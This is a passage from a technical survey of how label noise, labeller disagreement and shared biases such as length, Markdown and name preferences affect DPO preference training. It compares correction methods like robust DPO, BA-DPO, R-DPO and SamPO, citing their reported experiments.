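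With ε = 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. If 74% of the recorded labels favour A, the effective weight on "A is better" is 0.74 · 4/3 − 0.26 · 1/3 = 0.90, which is the true preference.

An older heuristic, *conservative DPO*, uses a plus sign where this formula has a minus and leaves out the division. The effective weight in the example is then 0.8 · 0.74 + 0.2 · 0.26, or 64%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 74%. Conservative DPO therefore doesn't undo the dilution, but it does prevent a single label from requiring an infinite ratio, since the best fit to one label is now 80%.

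Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its gradient adds ε/(1 − 2ε), one third in the example, to every pair's ordinary DPO weight, however well the policy already fits the label. The loss on a pair with one label therefore falls without limit, and faster than ordinary DPO's. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues accept that updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction when a label has flipped, and rely on most labels being correct. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the policy's parameters are bounded and that samples from the reference model cover the relevant features well.

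The correction requires the flip rate, which can't be worked out from the label frequencies alone. An observed preference of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. They also assume the same rate for every pair, although people surely make more mistakes on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

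Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to relax both requirements in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They leave the labels alone and build the flips into the model's prediction. Apart from a constant, their loss for each pair is

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(h) + ε · σ(−h)]

where h is now the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If 74% of labels favour A and ε = 0.2, the best fit has σ(h) = 0.90, just as with robust DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this very loss and set it aside as biased, because its average value differs from that of the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because its minimum is in the right place. For the policy, the location of the minimum is what matters.

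The two losses weight suspicious labels very differently. Under Wang and colleagues' loss, a pair's weight falls towards zero when the policy strongly favours the response labelled as worse, so such pairs have little effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the policy is wrong, it also suppresses the evidence that could correct it.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method needs only an upper bound on the flip rate, even if the rate varies from pair to pair. The proof depends on their assumption that, without noise, the better response would always win. If labellers are split 74 to 26 and none has made a mistake, assuming a flip rate of 20% turns their split into 90 to 10. Wang and colleagues list social bias among the causes of noise, but their method cannot correct a bias strong enough to reverse the majority, because the flip rate on the affected pairs would then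 be above one half.

### Experiments with added noise

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by deliberately flipping labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the noise rate ε on two tasks. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. One would expect this acceleration if the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, and became harmful only when the labels were completely random.

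Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave higher rewards to more positive text. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, flipped each label with a probability of 40%, and trained on 10,000 pairs. With clean labels, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99. With noisy labels, it was at 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400, and ended at 0.88 after 1,000. Conservative DPO ended at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82, while robust DPO stayed at 0.99 throughout. In the older pipeline, PPO with a reward model trained on the noisy labels scored 0.78 without robust DPO's correction for label noise and 0.94 with it.

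These conditions suit robust DPO well because the researchers flipped labels at random, using a rate they had chosen and applied equally to every pair. The advantage is smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, where they trained Llama-2-7B with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative version.

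Wang and colleagues compared more methods on two human-labelled datasets, one of Anthropic's dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-5 compare its outputs with those of the model before preference training. Each cell below gives the win rate with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, on top of any errors already in the datasets.

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
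|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO, another loss for noisy labels | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

Ordinary DPO lost about 16 points on each dataset when 40% of labels were flipped, and the robust losses held up better. More surprisingly, IPO beat DPO by 14 points on summaries before any labels were flipped, as much as the losses designed for noise did, although IPO contains no correction for flipped labels. Much of the benefit probably comes from not treating single labels as certain. IPO did poorly on film reviews, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the task or the settings. Wang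 and colleagues tuned every method separately, but they were also testing their own.

Their method also led on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, but by a smaller margin. With Llama-3.1-8B it won 74.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.7% for IPO, 72.1% for robust DPO and 65.4% for ordinary DPO.

### When labellers disagree

Wang and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, say that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. But researchers can't observe flipped labels directly, and they need an assumption to estimate an error rate from how often labellers disagree. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers would imply that about 16% of labels are flipped if every comparison had a right answer and every disagreement came from a mistake.

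A 73% preference for A can arise in two ways. Everyone might choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of people might always choose A while the other 27% always choose B. Both give the same label frequencies and the same rate of agreement between two people picked at random. To distinguish them, one has to ask the same person the same question again. In the first case, people would repeat their own answer only 61% of the time, while in the second they would always repeat it.

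Theorists disagree about which of these situations a preference probability describes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define it as the share of people who prefer A, so the only randomness is in who is asked. Wang and colleagues assume that the true preference is always 100%, which makes the minority mistaken by definition. DPO trains one policy for both groups of labellers, and at β = 0.1 that policy hardly ever writes the response that the 27% preferred. Correcting for a flip rate of 27% would remove what little influence their preference still has.

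*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates two sources of disagreement, noise and signal. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative errors, and researchers can reduce it by fixing the task. Signal comes from questions that people must answer from their own beliefs and experiences, and the paper recommends recording and studying this disagreement. Most tasks fall between these extremes.

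*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 contested comparisons from each of two datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement. Some labellers had missed errors in a response or judged them less serious. Many other disagreements concerned the format of an answer, the kind of reader it should suit, or taste. Labellers also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better. Few of these disagreements are label flips of the kind robust DPO requires, because they depend on what the responses contain.

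Carelessness seems to be a weak explanation for disagreement between labellers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of the prompt and the two responses each labeller read. In its dataset, labellers who read less of a response were no more likely to disagree.

A labeller may also have had no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows the term *non-attitude* for an answer given only because the task requires one, and distinguishes it from a preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out. It recommends excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, which tend to change when researchers repeat the question, and redesigning questions whose answers shift with the wording or context. Genuine differences in values should remain in the training data. DPO on single labels doesn't distinguish between these cases, and fits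 a non-attitude as strongly as a firm preference.

Some dataset builders remove examples that labellers disagree on. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the original release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes questions on which people really differ, so the remaining labels show more consensus than the labellers had.

Other methods keep labellers' disagreement and train the policy to account for it. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary DPO assumes uniform preferences and so favours the majority. Their EM-DPO infers different types of preference from the data, and a companion algorithm chooses the policy whose worst regret across those types is smallest. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) similarly proposes minimising the loss of whichever group the policy currently serves worst. This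 requires knowing which group each label came from, which a list of chosen and rejected responses doesn't record.

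## Which biases preference labels contain

A bias that labellers share is hard to measure because answers that differ in length or tone usually differ in quality too. Labellers may prefer longer answers because they like length, but also because longer answers tend to contain more. Any estimate of a bias therefore depends on whether and how the researchers held quality constant.

### Length and Markdown in MultiPref

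MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that record which labeller made each judgment. It has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each comparison. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the 26% of judgments that were ties and kept the remaining 30,847 as separate votes.

They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Without some such threshold, nearly every pair would have a "long" answer, and there would be no pairs of similar length for comparison. The long answer won 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.99. Other thresholds give similar results:

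| Minimum length ratio | Share of judgments | Log-odds for the longer answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73% | 0.91 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 0.99 | 73% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.04 | 74% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.05 | 74% |

The preference hardly grows once one answer is twice as long as the other, so labellers do not seem to reward every extra word.

Ferrara and colleagues did the same for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. In 26% of judgments only one answer used it, and that answer again won about 73% of the time (a log-odds of 0.98). Neither figure is adjusted for the other attribute. Long answers have more room for headings and lists, so the two figures may partly measure the same preference, and adding them could count it twice.

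### When a longer answer deserves to win

The raw win rate of longer answers overstates labellers' bias towards length, because some of those answers were better. For example, a person who asks how to repair a bicycle may need all ten steps.

To allow for this, quality and bias can be estimated together. Ferrara and colleagues trained a policy on the same votes and, for pairs where exactly one answer was long, fitted a number θ that was added to the log-odds of the long answer winning. Pairs of similar length show what labellers value apart from length. If the policy already rates a long answer higher on those grounds, quality explains part of its win and the fitted θ is smaller. θ was 0.77 to 0.81 with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 0.69 to 0.71 with one of 8 billion. At these values, the longer of two answers that the policy rates equally would win 67% to 69% of the time. By this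 estimate, the raw figure overstates the bias, but most of the bias remains after allowing for quality.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone cannot separate quality from labeller bias. If length is worth 0.5 to a careful reader and labellers add a bias of 0.49, they vote exactly as they would if length were worth nothing and their bias were 0.99. The fitted values depend on the convention that the policy starts with the reference model's habits and that any shared preference for length beyond them goes into θ. Choosing this convention means deciding what counts as quality. Separating quality from bias requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as judgments from people known to be unbiased, or answers that differ in only one respect.

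### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, produced pairs of that second kind to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because rewriting also changes other things, the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

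People showed no clear preference for flattery. The questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the altered answers agreed and praised the user. People chose the altered answers about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest preference. The flattery was also conspicuous. People might more often choose an answer that leaves out the case against the user's view without saying so.

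The results were different for lists. Models that judged the same pairs preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and reward models preferred it as often as people did. The preference for lists was far stronger in these pairs than in ordinary data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a mixture of preference datasets often used to train reward models. When only one answer had a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, a log-odds of 0.64. When only one answer had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers.

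Holding the content constant therefore doesn't always make a measured preference smaller, nor does it show that the preference is a mistake. If nine people in ten find the same facts easier to read as a list, the list is arguably better for that question. A model goes wrong when it applies what it learned from such pairs to questions where prose would serve the reader better.

To test length, the rewriting model padded a concise answer without adding much information. The models that judged these pairs preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. People in MultiPref chose longer answers 73% of the time, but those answers could also contain more content. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the judges differ, but they fit the view that part of the raw preference for length is justified. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and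 being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

### Confident and familiar wording

Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also change its claims, so it is hard to separate a confident tone from accuracy this way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked the facts separately. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

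Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers, however, marked more errors in the cautious answers. The researchers don't regard their own labels as strictly unbiased, because they also designed the study.

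Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation alone could mean either that good answers sound confident or that confident answers seem good. The error check supports the second explanation for at least part of the effect. These figures come from ratings of single answers written by 2023 models, so they do not translate directly into log-odds for today's preference pairs.

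The same study found that the overall rating fell much further when an answer refused a reasonable request than when it contained a factual error. Factual errors take more work to notice than refusals. Labellers also let their general impression of an answer affect specific judgments. When shown an answer written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

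People may also prefer wording that sounds familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this *typicality bias* and gives it as one reason models' answers become less varied after preference training. To separate it from quality, one could take answers that raters consider equally correct and helpful and check whether people tend to choose the one to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability. Even then, familiar wording may be easier to understand, so a preference for it, like a preference for length, may partly reflect quality.

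### What AI judges favour

The order in which an AI judge sees two answers biases its choice, and this bias is easy to isolate because the researcher controls the order. Suppose answer A has a real advantage of d in log-odds over B, and whichever answer comes first gains another b. The judge picks A with probability σ(d + b) when A is first and σ(d − b) when it is second. Half the difference between the two log-odds is b, so the researcher can measure the bias by having the judge compare every pair in both orders.

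With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when A comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, averaged over both orders for this reason. Shuffling the order also gives 60% over many labels, though each label is less reliable. The bias then behaves like random label error. The bias does more damage if position correlates with content, for example if one model's answers always come first. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem.

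AI judges also favour length, as the AlpacaEval experiment showed, but that experiment did not separate padding from useful detail. On the rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges differed most from people in their preferences for length and vagueness. The judges also chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs (log-odds of 1.1 to 1.7), while people were indifferent. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three have since been replaced, and newer models may behave differently, but datasets that older judges labelled still contain the old preferences.

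A judge model may also favour its own text or that of related models. Testing for this requires comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs, to see whether it overrates its own answers more than it overrates other models' answers. A high win rate for its own answers is not enough evidence, because those answers may be better. Dataset builders can prevent the most direct form of this bias by never letting a model score its own answers. The judge may still favour related models, which may have been trained on its output and share its style.

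### UltraFeedback and its scoring errors

GPT-4 judged some of its own answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train many open models, including Zephyr. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 should therefore have answered about 24% of the prompts, or some 15,000, and then scored its own answer alongside three others.

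The builders took several precautions. They picked models of different sizes from the same families, so that a style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written standard for each score. It received all four answers together and had to explain its ratings. In a separate step, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score for each answer.

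DPO needs pairs, so the four scored answers had to be reduced to one chosen and one rejected response. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the version used for Zephyr, which took the answer with the highest overall score from the critiques as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Some of those scores were wrong. The data company Argilla found answers that had harsh critiques but scores of 10, the maximum. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it.

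Argilla then built a new version that averaged the four separate ratings, chose the answer with the highest average, and required the rejected answer to have a lower one. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that this changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. The known errors explain only a small part of this. Most of the changes came from summarising GPT-4's opinion differently, and near-ties probably made the chosen answer easy to change. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 often gave identical scores to the two answers in a pair.

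Even with the new labels, Argilla's model did not clearly beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. It won 91.4% of comparisons against Zephyr's 90.6%, a difference well within chance for 805 instructions. Argilla also noticed that high overall scores tended to go to answers from weaker models. A GPT-4 bias towards its own text should produce the opposite pattern, so the scoring errors may have hidden any such bias in that version of the labels.

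The errors may also affect a result in the original paper. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged ratings and another on the overall scores, and tested both on human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project. The first predicted 65.2% of choices correctly and the second 62.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to the separate ratings and to showing GPT-4 all four answers at once, but faulty overall scores may also explain it.

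Other cleaned versions of UltraFeedback remove the prompts taken from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model trained on the original dataset has already seen these test questions. YodelJudo's *TruthfulQA contamination*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists two datasets without this problem, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Argilla. Removing the prompts makes TruthfulQA scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct GPT-4's judgments on the remaining prompts.

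*When Data is the Algorithm* cites agreement of 59% to 68% between UltraFeedback's labels and human ones. An independently trained reward model ranked 75% of the pairs in the same order as the labels. Neither figure separates random error from bias, since a judge that consistently favoured longer answers could produce either.

Preference labels also depend on what the scoring is meant to measure. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, rescored 500 random pairs from the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model that scored only safety agreed 45.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The study concludes that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. However, when a prompt raises no safety issue, a safety score gives little basis for choosing between responses, so random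 pairs are a weak test of how GPT-4 resolved real conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

### Who labels, and with what instructions

UltraFeedback's labels record the preferences of one model following one set of written standards. Human labels similarly depend on whom researchers recruit. Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same site for most of their tests, recruiting fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a test for AI-related tasks. They found these participants indifferent to flattery, but people elsewhere, or people asking about their own opinions, might respond differently.

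In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts labelled each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. No one belonged to both groups. If both experts prefer one answer and both crowdworkers prefer the other, a majority vote gives no winner. *ResponseRank* picked one of the four judgments at random to imitate ordinary data collection. When the groups split this way, that method records the experts' view half the time.

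Groups of labellers can differ widely when a judgment takes knowledge or patience. The clearest case is Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers with the researchers, in which the two groups found different numbers of errors in the same text. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that different groups of experts may also disagree, and recommends clear guidelines and written reasons alongside the rankings.

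The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, a human-labelled dataset, told labellers to concentrate on the substance of a response, and each labeller wrote a justification. A language model then searched the justifications for 24 possible influences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 5.9% of the justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned signs of agreement with the user, and presents this as evidence that the guidelines worked. They may have worked, but people do not always know what swayed them, and labellers who have been told to ignore style have a reason not to mention it. A better test would give the same pairs of responses to two groups with different guidelines and compare their choices.

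The length allowed for a justification also affects which qualities labellers mention. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited labellers to one or two sentences, and the average justification fell from 483 characters in the earlier dataset to 215. Fewer justifications mentioned any given quality, such as correctness. Labellers had less room to mention correctness, so this drop is weak evidence that they cared less about it.

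An AI judge's instructions are easy to vary. He and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the same prompts in six ways and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. Asking the judge for a plain score for one answer at a time worked best, raising the model's average over five benchmarks from 34.0 before training to 43.5. Comparing pairs of answers without guidelines gave 41.5, and adding explanations and a detailed checklist for each task gave 40.3. The researchers conclude that checklists restrict the judge too much. But several of these benchmarks also use AI judges, so a higher score could also mean that the labels and the tests share the same biases.

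Most of the measured biases concern features that a program can detect or a language model can rewrite. Much less is known about social biases, such as favouring an answer because it appears to come from a man or a woman. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its labellers and marks responses with social attributes, so they added signatures to UltraFeedback's answers and simulated labellers who preferred certain names.

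## How a bias shared by labellers enters the model

Those simulated labellers follow a model that Ferrara and colleagues built to study how a preference for some attribute gets from the labels into the policy. It changes the Bradley-Terry formula in one place. Each labeller k has a personal number θₖ, and adds it to the reward of any response that carries the attribute. If response A carries the attribute and B does not, the labeller prefers A with probability

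σ(r(x, A) + θₖ − r(x, B))

If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the bonus cancels and the ordinary formula applies. A labeller with θₖ = 1 picks the response with the attribute 73% of the time when the two are equally good. A negative θₖ means the labeller dislikes the attribute.

Ordinary DPO assumes that every θₖ is zero. It can only account for the extra votes by giving responses with the attribute a higher implicit reward, which makes the policy write them more often. The proposed correction, *bias-adjusted DPO* (BA-DPO), fits the bonuses alongside the policy. For each pair it minimises

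−log σ(h + θₖ · d)

where h is again the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The number d is 1 if only the chosen response carries the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The bonus is simply added to the reward, so the normaliser Z(x) cancels just as it does in DPO, and there is still no need for a reward model.

The bonus changes how much each pair affects the policy. With θₖ = 1, a pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the response with the favoured attribute won, because bias already explains part of that result. The weight rises to 0.73 if the response without the attribute won.

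### Only the shared part reaches the policy

Suppose one labeller gives every response with the attribute a bonus of 1.5, and another gives a bonus of 0.5. The average bonus is 1, and the labellers deviate from it by +0.5 and −0.5. A policy can represent the average, which depends only on the prompt and the response, but not the deviations, because it has no input that identifies the labeller. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no policy can represent the deviations unless they are all zero.

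Disagreement between labellers can still weaken the shared part of their bias. Suppose three labellers have bonuses of 2.5, 1 and −0.5, which also average 1. When shown two equally good responses, they pick the one with the attribute 92%, 73% and 38% of the time. The average is 68%, which corresponds to a log-odds of 0.74 instead of 1. A policy trained on their pooled votes still learns a preference for the attribute, but a weaker one than the average labeller has.

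In the model, each labeller's bonus is fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a labeller's judgments shift with the conditions of the work. If the same conditions affect many labellers at once, their temporary biases become part of the shared bias. Checking whether the labellers agree would not reveal this, because they would err in the same direction.

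### What the labels leave open

As with length and quality, the labels do not determine how large the shared bias is. Adding c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every labeller's bonus leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only such change possible, apart from reward shifts that do not affect DPO either. The votes never determine the average bonus, but they determine the differences between labellers' bonuses if comparisons judged by more than one labeller link the whole pool.

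The choice of c strongly affects the policy. Under the formula for the best policy, adding c to the reward for an attribute multiplies the odds of a response with that attribute, relative to the same response without it, by e^(c/β). If the policy starts at even odds and β is 0.1, a c of 0.1 raises the attribute's frequency from 50% to 73%, and a c of 0.34 raises it to 97%. Two fits that match every vote equally well can therefore produce one policy that signs half its letters with a woman's name and another that almost always does.

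Someone has to choose how often the corrected policy should produce the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate, which preserves any bias that model has. If the reference model signs 80% of its letters with men's names, so will the corrected policy. Another obvious option is to set a target, such as one half. That makes sense for names but not for length, because there is no fair number of words for an answer.

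The loss does not enforce the default. The policy and the fitted bonus can both absorb the shared preference, and whichever learns faster absorbs most of it. Ferrara and colleagues therefore gave the bonus a much higher learning rate than the policy. In a test with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, they made the policy learn four times as fast. The share of bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for another. Giving each labeller a separate bonus, with no shared component, also works badly, because each bonus then learns from only one person's votes.

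### Planted preferences for names

To test the method on labels with a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and added signatures to most of them. The signatures used 89 first names from published lists, and each name signals both a gender (woman or man) and a race (black or white). Sixty simulated labellers, in three groups of 20, supplied four votes per pair. The planted bonus averaged about 1 each for woman-coded and black-coded names, though one group was biased against black-coded names. In a fifth of the pairs, the two answers were identical except for the name.

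The reference model had learned from answers with randomly assigned names, so it started near an even split. But 79% of its sampled signatures had black-coded names, because many of those names begin with the same few tokens and the sampling method favours common first tokens. The researchers therefore measured the probability of each name at the point of signing instead of counting names in samples.

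| Model | Woman-coded, 0.5B | Black-coded, 0.5B | Woman-coded, 8B | Black-coded, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one bonus for all | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| BA-DPO, shared bonus plus deviations | 54.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |

DPO turned a moderate preference into near-certainty in both the 0.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift without lowering a reward model's scores, which were measured after the signatures were stripped. A third model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results.

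With β at 0.1, DPO shifted the policy this far after fitting only part of the bias in the labels. On pairs that differed only in the name, the labels favoured woman-coded names by 0.95 in log-odds and black-coded names by 0.70. In one run, returning the smaller DPO policy to an even split would have required changing the reward by about 0.34 for gender and 0.51 for race. The policy had therefore learned a little over a third of the gender preference and about three quarters of the race preference.

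Fitting a deviation for each labeller made almost no difference to the policy, as the theory predicts, but it described the labellers well. The fitted bonuses correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 and 0.98, and they predicted votes about as accurately as the planted values did. A developer could use them to audit labellers, though Ferrara and colleagues advise treating such estimates as personal data.

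The researchers also repaired a policy that DPO had already biased, this time by setting a target. No labeller took part in this stage. The policy answered new prompts, and the researchers made copies of each answer with different names. They trained on every pair in both orders, so the labels cancelled out and only a fixed bonus in the loss pushed the policy in either direction. After some calibration, the rates fell from 96% and 99% to 50% and 47%.

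These conditions favour BA-DPO because the simulated labellers vote according to the same formula that the method fits, and their bias concerns a short signature that a program can read. The experiment measures how a marker in the text spreads through training and does not provide evidence about human prejudice.

### Length in MultiPref

The votes in MultiPref come from real people, whose biases may not follow the formula. After DPO on these votes, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens for the 0.5B model and from 310 to 378 tokens for the 8B model. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase for both models and for Mistral-7B.

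Removing half may or may not be right, since some longer answers deserve to win. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also used the policy's implicit reward to predict votes on held-out pairs. They compared its accuracy on pairs where one answer was much longer and pairs where the answers were similar in length. A policy that has learned the labellers' preference for length should do better on the first kind. DPO did better by 13 percentage points at 0.5B and 9 at 8B, whereas BA-DPO did better by 0 to 5 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a policy is neutral about length, because the difference in quality may also be easier to see in one kind of pair than in the other.

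The underlying accuracies are low. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5B model, DPO predicted 64% of votes when the responses differed in length and only 52% when their lengths were similar. BA-DPO predicted 53% and 52%. At this size, DPO's ability to predict unseen votes came almost entirely from a preference for length.

A reward model gave BA-DPO's shorter answers 6.1 at 8B, compared with 6.5 for DPO. Scores rose with length across all the methods tested, so they can't show whether the shorter answers were as good. The study also has only one dataset with real labellers, MultiPref.

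### Why formatting hardly changed

MultiPref's labellers favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length. Yet DPO raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58% to 62% in the 0.5B model, which is within the variation between runs, and from 56% to 57% in the 8B model. These figures are adjusted for the change in length, so they exclude any Markdown that appeared only because the answers were longer.

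Ferrara and colleagues give no firm explanation. One likely reason is that the data contain less evidence about formatting, since fewer than half as many votes compared responses that differed in Markdown as compared responses that clearly differed in length. But the policy still learned some of the formatting preference. Its implicit reward predicted votes about 7 percentage points better when the formatting differed, and BA-DPO closed that gap at 0.5B and halved it at 8B.

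The policy may also have had little room to change how often it used Markdown. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimisation shifts the probability of a yes-or-no attribute in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's probability of producing it for that prompt. If training triples the odds of Markdown and the reference model uses it half the time for every prompt, the rate rises from 50% to 75%. If the reference model instead uses it 99% of the time for half the prompts (recipes, say) and 1% of the time for the rest, the average rises only from 50% to 51%. Length, by contrast, can grow a little on almost every prompt. This explanation of the MultiPref result is a guess, but it fits both the larger gap and the stable rate.

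Training can also amplify formatting biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model can learn a strong preference for a format even when less than 1% of the data is biased, and that online iterative DPO then readily exploits this preference.

### Corrections designed for length

Researchers noticed DPO's effect on length well before BA-DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. Its implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but on the model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward.

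Their correction, R-DPO, charges the policy α for each token. The loss becomes

−log σ(h + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

which is the BA-DPO loss with a bonus per token that the developer sets in advance. The setting is delicate. At α = 0.005, an answer with 200 extra tokens gets a bonus of 1. At α = 0.02 the bonus is 4, as if labellers would choose the longer of two equally good answers 98% of the time.

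Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO adds a length bias of its own. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if every token's log-ratio rises by the same amount, a 300-token response gains three times as much reward as a 100-token one. Their method, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from each response before summing. This bias would not apply to Markdown, which may be another reason formatting changed less.

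One experiment used two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after DPO on the first subset and 40.6 after DPO on the second. Using SamPO instead of DPO on the second subset raised the average to 49.7. On the full dataset, DPO made this model's answers 40% to 45% longer, but it did not change the length of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training.

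Group-DRO, which comes from work on disagreement between groups, puts more weight on whichever group the policy currently fits worst. Ferrara and colleagues ran all three corrections on MultiPref, using α = 0.005 for R-DPO. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy described above.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
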